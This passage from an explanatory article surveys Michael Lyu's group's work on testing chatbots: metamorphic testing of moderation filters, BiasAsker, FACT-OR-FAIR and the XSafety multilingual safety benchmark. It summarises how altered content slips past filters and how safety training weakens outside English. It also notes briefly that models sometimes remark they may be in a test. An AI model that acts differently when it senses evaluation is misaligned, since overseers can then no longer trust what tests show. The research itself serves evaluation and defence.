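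He also described a split between testers, who try to break a program with unusual inputs, and people who measure reliability, who want tests that resemble normal use. One way to reconcile them is a *test compression factor*. If a program fails every two hours in testing and every 50 hours in ordinary use, the factor is 25, and the team can multiply later test results by it. But the factor has to come from experience, and companies were reluctant to collect failure data carefully, let alone share them.

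In a course at Southern Methodist University in Texas, Tian (2005), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, referred students to the "Lyu book" for its chapter on models. Six years later, Tian was still referring students to it for CASRE and other tools. A single course is weak evidence of wide influence, but it shows that a teacher found the book useful 15 years after publication.

Industry was slower to take up the method. Lyu cites a count of more than 50 organisations that had adopted it, including AT&T, IBM, NASA and Microsoft, and calls this a small number compared with all the world's software producers. Managers could see what the measurements cost but not the failures they prevented, and the number of models to choose from put people off. Many projects announced targets such as "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Lyu wrote that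 few could show they had met their target.

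## How have Lyu and his students tested AI systems, and what did they find?

The handbook's methods count failures, so they only work if a tester can recognise one. This is easy with the parking machine, because the tester can work out the length of a stay by hand and compare it with the bill. A way of judging whether an output is right, such as this calculation, is called a *test oracle*. A chatbot's answer usually has no single correct value to compare with. The question of whether tall people make good neighbours, for example, could have thousands of acceptable replies and as many unacceptable ones. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and Lyu's students have devoted much of their AI work to finding ways around it.

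### Testing without the right answer

*Metamorphic testing* checks a program's outputs against each other. Suppose a tester is checking a program that calculates sines, but doesn't know the sine of 37°. She does know that $\sin x$ must equal $\sin(180° - x)$, so she runs the program on 37° and 143°. If the outputs differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong. If they match, both may still be wrong, since a program that always returned twice the sine would pass. N-version programming has the same weakness when versions share a fault.

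*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the filters that websites use against abuse, scams and pornography. A filter that blocks a message should also block an altered version that people still understand in the same way, but commercial filters from Google, Baidu and Huawei often let the altered version through. A November 2025 paper, listed in *Postdoctoral Fellows*, the Chinese University of Hong Kong's list of publications by members of Lyu's group, extends the method to audio.

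Wenxuan Wang, the first author of both papers, was Lyu's doctoral student, and his thesis covers most of the group's early work on chatbots. The thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024), divides the subject into correctness, toxicity and fairness. To test correctness, FactChecker turns facts from large databases into questions, and LogicAsker turns the rules of formal logic into reasoning problems in ordinary language. Both tools avoid the oracle problem because the correct answer is known before the question is written.

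That doesn't work for toxicity and fairness, where the thesis places MTTM and two tests described below, XSafety and BiasAsker. The thesis also includes a test of cultural bias, with questions to ChatGPT in several languages about things like public holidays and songs. When the question was in a language other than English, the answers had more to do with English-speaking culture than with the culture of that language.

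Students led this work. Wang is first author of the MTTM and XSafety papers and shares first authorship of BiasAsker with Yuxuan Wan. Lyu is listed last, as the head of a laboratory usually is. In his acknowledgements, Wang thanks Lyu for letting him explore topics freely. He also thanks two mentors at the AI Lab of the Chinese internet company Tencent, where he and two of his co-authors were interns when they worked on XSafety. The results therefore reflect the group Lyu built more than his own ideas.

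### BiasAsker

*BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with two lists. One contains 841 social groups, such as chess players and Catholics, merged from three earlier datasets. The other contains properties people attribute to groups, such as "are poor" or "have crazy names". The researchers took these from annotated posts on Twitter, Reddit and hate sites, removing each sentence's subject so that the rest could be attached to any group. They report 8,110 properties, but their annotators had marked 3,089 of these for discarding, including "are ok". Wang's thesis uses the remaining total, 5,021.

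Pairing the lists lets the software generate questions about prejudices that nobody in the original posts had expressed. Many commercial chatbots had stock replies to insulting questions, so the researchers also asked about the opposite of each property. Microsoft's Xiaobing, for example, avoided saying which of two groups was more stupid but said which was smarter.

The questions take three forms. A yes-no question might be "Do you agree that tall people are smarter than short people?" A choice question asks which of the two is smart, and a why-question asks why tall people are smarter. BiasAsker counts an answer as biased if it agrees, names just one of the two groups, or gives an explanation. It detects agreement by searching for wording close to any of 64 expressions, such as "for sure", and explanations by searching for words like "because". The test doesn't require a list of right answers,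 because it assumes only that the chatbot shouldn't take sides.

The team tested ten systems, eight of them commercial. Six could be questioned automatically, and each got 18,396 questions comparing two groups. Researchers had to type the questions into the other four, including ChatGPT, so they used only 780. According to the paper, the worst system, Vivo's phone assistant Jovi, gave biased answers 32.83% of the time, and the average across all ten was 20%. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, 2.72%.

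The highest figure, Jovi's, can't be right, because an overall rate can't be higher than all the rates it combines. The paper also gives separate rates for seven attributes, such as age and race, and Jovi's highest is 32.47%, for age. Averaging the seven rates, weighted by the number of pairs of groups in each attribute, gives the paper's overall rate for seven of the ten systems, including ChatGPT. For the other three, it gives about 17% for Jovi, 17% for OPPO's Breeno and 13% for Xiaomi's XiaoAi, roughly half the published rates. Those published rates seem to come from dividing the number of biased answers by too few questions. With the corrected rates, the average falls to about 15%, and the highest is 25%, for GPT-3, the older OpenAI model.

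To check BiasAsker, two co-authors labelled 3,000 answers by hand. The team then selected 1,300 biased and 1,300 unbiased ones, and BiasAsker classified 93% of them correctly. If its mistakes were equally common in both halves, a chatbot that never gave a biased answer would still score 7%. ChatGPT scored less than that, so BiasAsker must have made fewer mistakes on ChatGPT's answers. Still, the difference between Cleverbot's 7.2% and Tencent's 6.1% is too small to support much of a conclusion.

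The rate also probably measures more than bias. A chatbot that agrees with everything will say that tall people are smarter than short people, and then that short people are smarter than tall people. BiasAsker counts both answers toward the rate, although together they favour neither group.

### Measuring unequal treatment

A second measure, the relative bias rate, deals with this problem by asking about one group at a time. The share of questions on which the chatbot favours a group is that group's preference rate, and the relative bias rate is the variance of these rates. Suppose a chatbot favours one group in 5 of 10 questions and another in 2 of 10. The preference rates are 0.5 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.35, so the relative bias rate is

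$$\frac{(0.5-0.35)^2 + (0.2-0.35)^2}{2} = 0.0225$$

Some of this could be luck. If the questions are a random sample and the chatbot really favours each group 35% of the time, each observed rate has a variance of $0.35 \times 0.65 / 10$, or about 0.023. The expected relative bias rate for two groups is half that, about 0.011, so a chatbot that treats the groups identically would on average get about half the score in the example.

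The paper does not account for chance. Each group got 336 questions in the automatic tests, enough to keep the effect of chance small, but only 60 in the manual tests. Some of the paper's comparisons also split the questions by type of property, which leaves even fewer in each group.

The systems rank very differently on the two measures. GPT-3 has one of the highest rates of biased answers but the second-lowest average relative bias, 0.0032, as one would expect from a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked. DialoGPT, a research model from Microsoft, has the highest average relative bias, 0.0697, and favoured men over every other gender group. Jovi tended to favour women.

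ChatGPT's relative bias was 0.0085 on average and highest for body type. When asked to confirm that short people are smart, ChatGPT said they have to use their brains more to make up for their height. It didn't agree when asked the same about tall people. Among age and gender groups, it most often favoured old people and transgender people, whom the other chatbots favoured less. Wan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT to avoid common prejudices.

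Some comparisons have a factual answer. Two professions may really differ in average income, and BiasAsker would count a correct answer as bias. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) separate factuality from fairness in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, a later paper that Lyu co-authored. They start from 19 published statistics and ask some questions about the facts and others about individuals, where a group average shouldn't decide the answer. They also prove that there is a trade-off between the two. For example, if 90% of the people in a profession are women, pictures of its members can reflect that share or show men and women equally often, but not both. Of the six language models and four image generators they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 did particularly well. The questions differ from BiasAsker's, so the results can't show how much chatbots improved between 2023 and 2025.

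### Are chatbots equally safe in every language?

Companies mostly use English examples to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a set of prompts for testing how well this training carries over to other languages. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, split evenly among 14 categories such as insults, crime and mental health. Six of the categories cover attempts to get a model to break its rules.

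Most of the prompts came from a Chinese collection. The team removed those that only made sense in China and had professional translators correct a machine translation of the rest. The translators changed 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second. All four models that the team tested gave more unsafe answers in every other language they supported than in English:

| Model | Unsafe in English | Average for other languages | Worst language |
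|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | Bengali, 37.4% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 10.3% | 18.7% | Japanese, 29.9% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat (Meta) | 14.6% | 23.6% | Hindi, 36.5% |
| Vicuna (open source) | 6.0% | 33.4% | Bengali, 81.6% |

Models tended to do worst in languages that are rare in their training text. English made up almost 93% of GPT-3's training text and Bengali less than 0.01%. OpenAI hadn't published the figures for ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-3's as a guide.

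The team then told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. The share of unsafe answers in non-English languages fell from 16.8% to 9.7%, though the test covered only four languages and three of the 14 categories. The rate fell most in Russian, from 13.0% to 2.7%, and least in Japanese, from 23.7% to 20.3%.

### How good is an automatic judge?

People couldn't read all the answers, so ChatGPT judged those in 13 of the 14 categories after Google Translate had put them into English. The other category was multiple choice and had an answer key. Three human annotators checked 1,400 of ChatGPT's judgements and found 88.5% correct. The 11.5% error rate is larger than many of the differences between languages. For instance, LLaMA-2's 14.6% in English and 16.8% in French are too close to rank using ChatGPT's judgements alone.

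In a larger human check, two people labelled 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2, in eight languages and five categories. They found 2.3% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, compared with an average of 8.5% in the other seven languages. The judge's figures, 2.0% and 10.4%, overstated the gap but had its direction right. The judge was less reliable at ranking the other languages. It rated 10.0% of ChatGPT's French answers and 8.0% of its Spanish answers unsafe, while the human annotators found 6.6% and 9.5%. The larger check did not cover Arabic or Bengali, and Bengali was the language in which ChatGPT did worst.

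ChatGPT did not favor its own answers when judging safety. It rated 9.3% of them unsafe, compared with the annotators' 7.7%, and it understated LLaMA-2's rate. GPT-4, though a stronger model, was a worse judge. In 100 cases where the two models disagreed, human annotators sided with ChatGPT 76 times, mostly because GPT-4 had marked harmless answers as unsafe. Researchers are still studying how reliably models judge safety, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cites XSafety.

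### What these results say about newer models

The 2023 percentages describe models that their makers have long since replaced. Later work suggests the language gap outlasted those models for a while. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models with XSafety and two other sets of prompts, and wrote that people who use AI in languages other than English are still less protected. They reduced the harmful answers by adjusting about 3% of each model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Small open models aren't a good guide to the leading commercial ones, so the current size of the gap in those is uncertain.

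Running XSafety again on a new model wouldn't fully settle the matter, because XSafety has been public for years and the model might have trained on it. Wang and colleagues passed over well-known prompt collections from OpenAI and Anthropic for the same reason. Lyu is a co-author of C2LEVA, a 2025 evaluation designed to avoid such contamination, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Current Ph.D. Students*.

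A newer problem is that models' answers or written reasoning sometimes include a remark that the model may be in a test. A parking machine calculates the same bill for a tester as for a customer, but if a chatbot's answers depend on whether the prompt looks like a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in normal use. BiasAsker's questions would be easy to recognise as a test because they come from a few fixed templates.

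Even without this problem, neither test estimates how often an ordinary user will see a bad answer. XSafety has the same number of prompts in every category, whereas an operational profile would weight each category by how often people ask that kind of question. The tests are better suited to finding weaknesses and comparing models.

### From chatbots' answers to the systems behind them

Lyu's newest papers on AI are closer to his earlier work. A 2026 survey he wrote with Guangba Yu and others covers failures in AI systems and fault injection, a technique he had worked on at Bell Laboratories. L4, from 2025, searches logs to find out why a large language model's training has failed. LLMGuard, from June 2026, uses several AI agents to diagnose faults in services that run language models for customers. A failure in these papers may be a crashed training run or a stalled service, which an operator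 can recognise much more easily than a biased answer.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), whose code Lyu's laboratory hosts, took up the old question of how a system survives a faulty part by putting mistakes into the messages of AI agents working as a team. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent supervised two others who could consult each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% under two other arrangements. When agents could challenge each other's work and an additional agent inspected and corrected their messages, the teams recovered from up to 96.4% of the errors. These agents caught mistakes by communicating, unlike the teams in N-version programming, which work in isolation.

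Lyu has also co-authored recent papers on code written by AI. A 2024 study shows that code-completion tools can memorise passwords and other credentials from their training code, and an October 2026 article covers how fast AI-written code runs. The MSR 2026 conference website also lists his paper on SEER, a method for improving the reasoning that models write out before they produce code.

The project behind his 2024 fellowship has similar aims. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, it will evaluate, explore and apply language models that write code, to make software cheaper to develop and as reliable as possible. The university expects these models to greatly reduce the cost of turning a creative idea into software, and compares their effect with that of cheap computing and communications.

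Lyu has said little in public about where AI is heading. His CUHK home page lists "AI for SE, SE for AI" among his interests, meaning the use of AI in software engineering and of software engineering methods on AI. Neither that page nor the project description states a position on AI regulation or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The XSafety paper's conclusion calls on policymakers to work with researchers and developers on safety across languages, but one sentence in a paper with seven authors is poor evidence of Lyu's own politics.
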